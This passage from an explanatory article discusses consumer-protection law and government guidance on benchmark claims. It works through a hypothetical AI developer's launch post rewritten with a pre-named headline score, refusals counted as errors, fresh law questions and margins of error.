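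Consumer protection law applies to launch posts, and a post can break it even if every statement in it is accurate. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, factually correct information can also deceive through its overall presentation, although the directive protects consumers and not business customers.

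The invented developer could probably defend "a leap in legal reasoning", because the law score did rise. Its defence would be weaker if it used that score alone to advertise "our most intelligent model yet". Even then, a regulator would have to show that the missing overall score mattered to customers. The Workado case was much easier, since independent tests contradicted the company's accuracy claim.

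Government guidance goes further than the law but is voluntary. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for testing language models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, the draft recommends that testers give confidence intervals and limit their claims to what a benchmark measures. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for an international network of government AI institutes, covers how to choose and design evaluations but not how to interpret their results, which is the stage at which salvaging happens.

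### The invented launch, rewritten

Suppose the invented developer had followed the rules instead of opening its launch post with the law result. Before testing, it named the overall score as its headline result. The new model refused to answer 12 medicine questions, and the developer counted those as wrong answers. After seeing the results, it picked out law and paid an outside organisation to test both models on 200 new law questions.

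| Result | Questions | Old model | New model | Change (points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, named in advance | 2,000 | 71.2% | 71.0% | −0.2 | ±2.0 |
| Law, picked out after testing | 200 | 62.0% | 74.0% | +12.0 | ±6.5 |
| Law, new questions | 200 | 63.0% | 72.0% | +9.0 | ±6.5 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 65.0% | 66.5% | +1.5 | ±6.6 |
| Computing | 200 | 70.0% | 71.0% | +1.0 | ±6.3 |
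| Physics | 200 | 69.0% | 68.0% | −1.0 | ±6.4 |
| Philosophy | 200 | 74.0% | 72.5% | −1.5 | ±6.1 |
| Economics | 200 | 73.0% | 71.0% | −2.0 | ±6.2 |
| History | 200 | 78.0% | 76.0% | −2.0 | ±5.8 |
| Biology | 200 | 76.0% | 73.5% | −2.5 | ±6.0 |
| Chemistry | 200 | 70.0% | 67.5% | −2.5 | ±6.4 |
| Medicine, 12 refusals counted as wrong | 200 | 75.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 | ±6.2 |

(The overall score does not include the new law questions.)

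The 12 refusals show why exclusions matter. If the developer had left them out of the total, the new model would have scored 1,420 out of 1,988 overall, or 71.4%, which is a small rise from 71.2% instead of a small fall. Its score in medicine would have been 140 out of 188, or 74.5%, and the drop there would have almost disappeared.

The gain in law easily passes the interaction test, because it was 13.6 points better than the change in the other nine subjects combined (about 3.9 standard errors). But nine points is a better estimate of the gain than 12, because the developer chose to highlight law before seeing the new results.

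Readers of the original post would probably have thought that the new model was much better in general. They would learn from the rewritten table that it is better at law and about the same overall. A hospital would also see the drop in medicine and have good reason to run its own tests before switching, although some of the drop may be bad luck because medicine is the worst of ten results.

The developer could still advertise the improvement, perhaps with the headline "Nine points better at law, no clear change overall". The launch would then be a partial match under the four-part test instead of a full one, because the developer would no longer give law more prominence than the overall score. The overall result would still be disappointing, and the developer would still have chosen law late.
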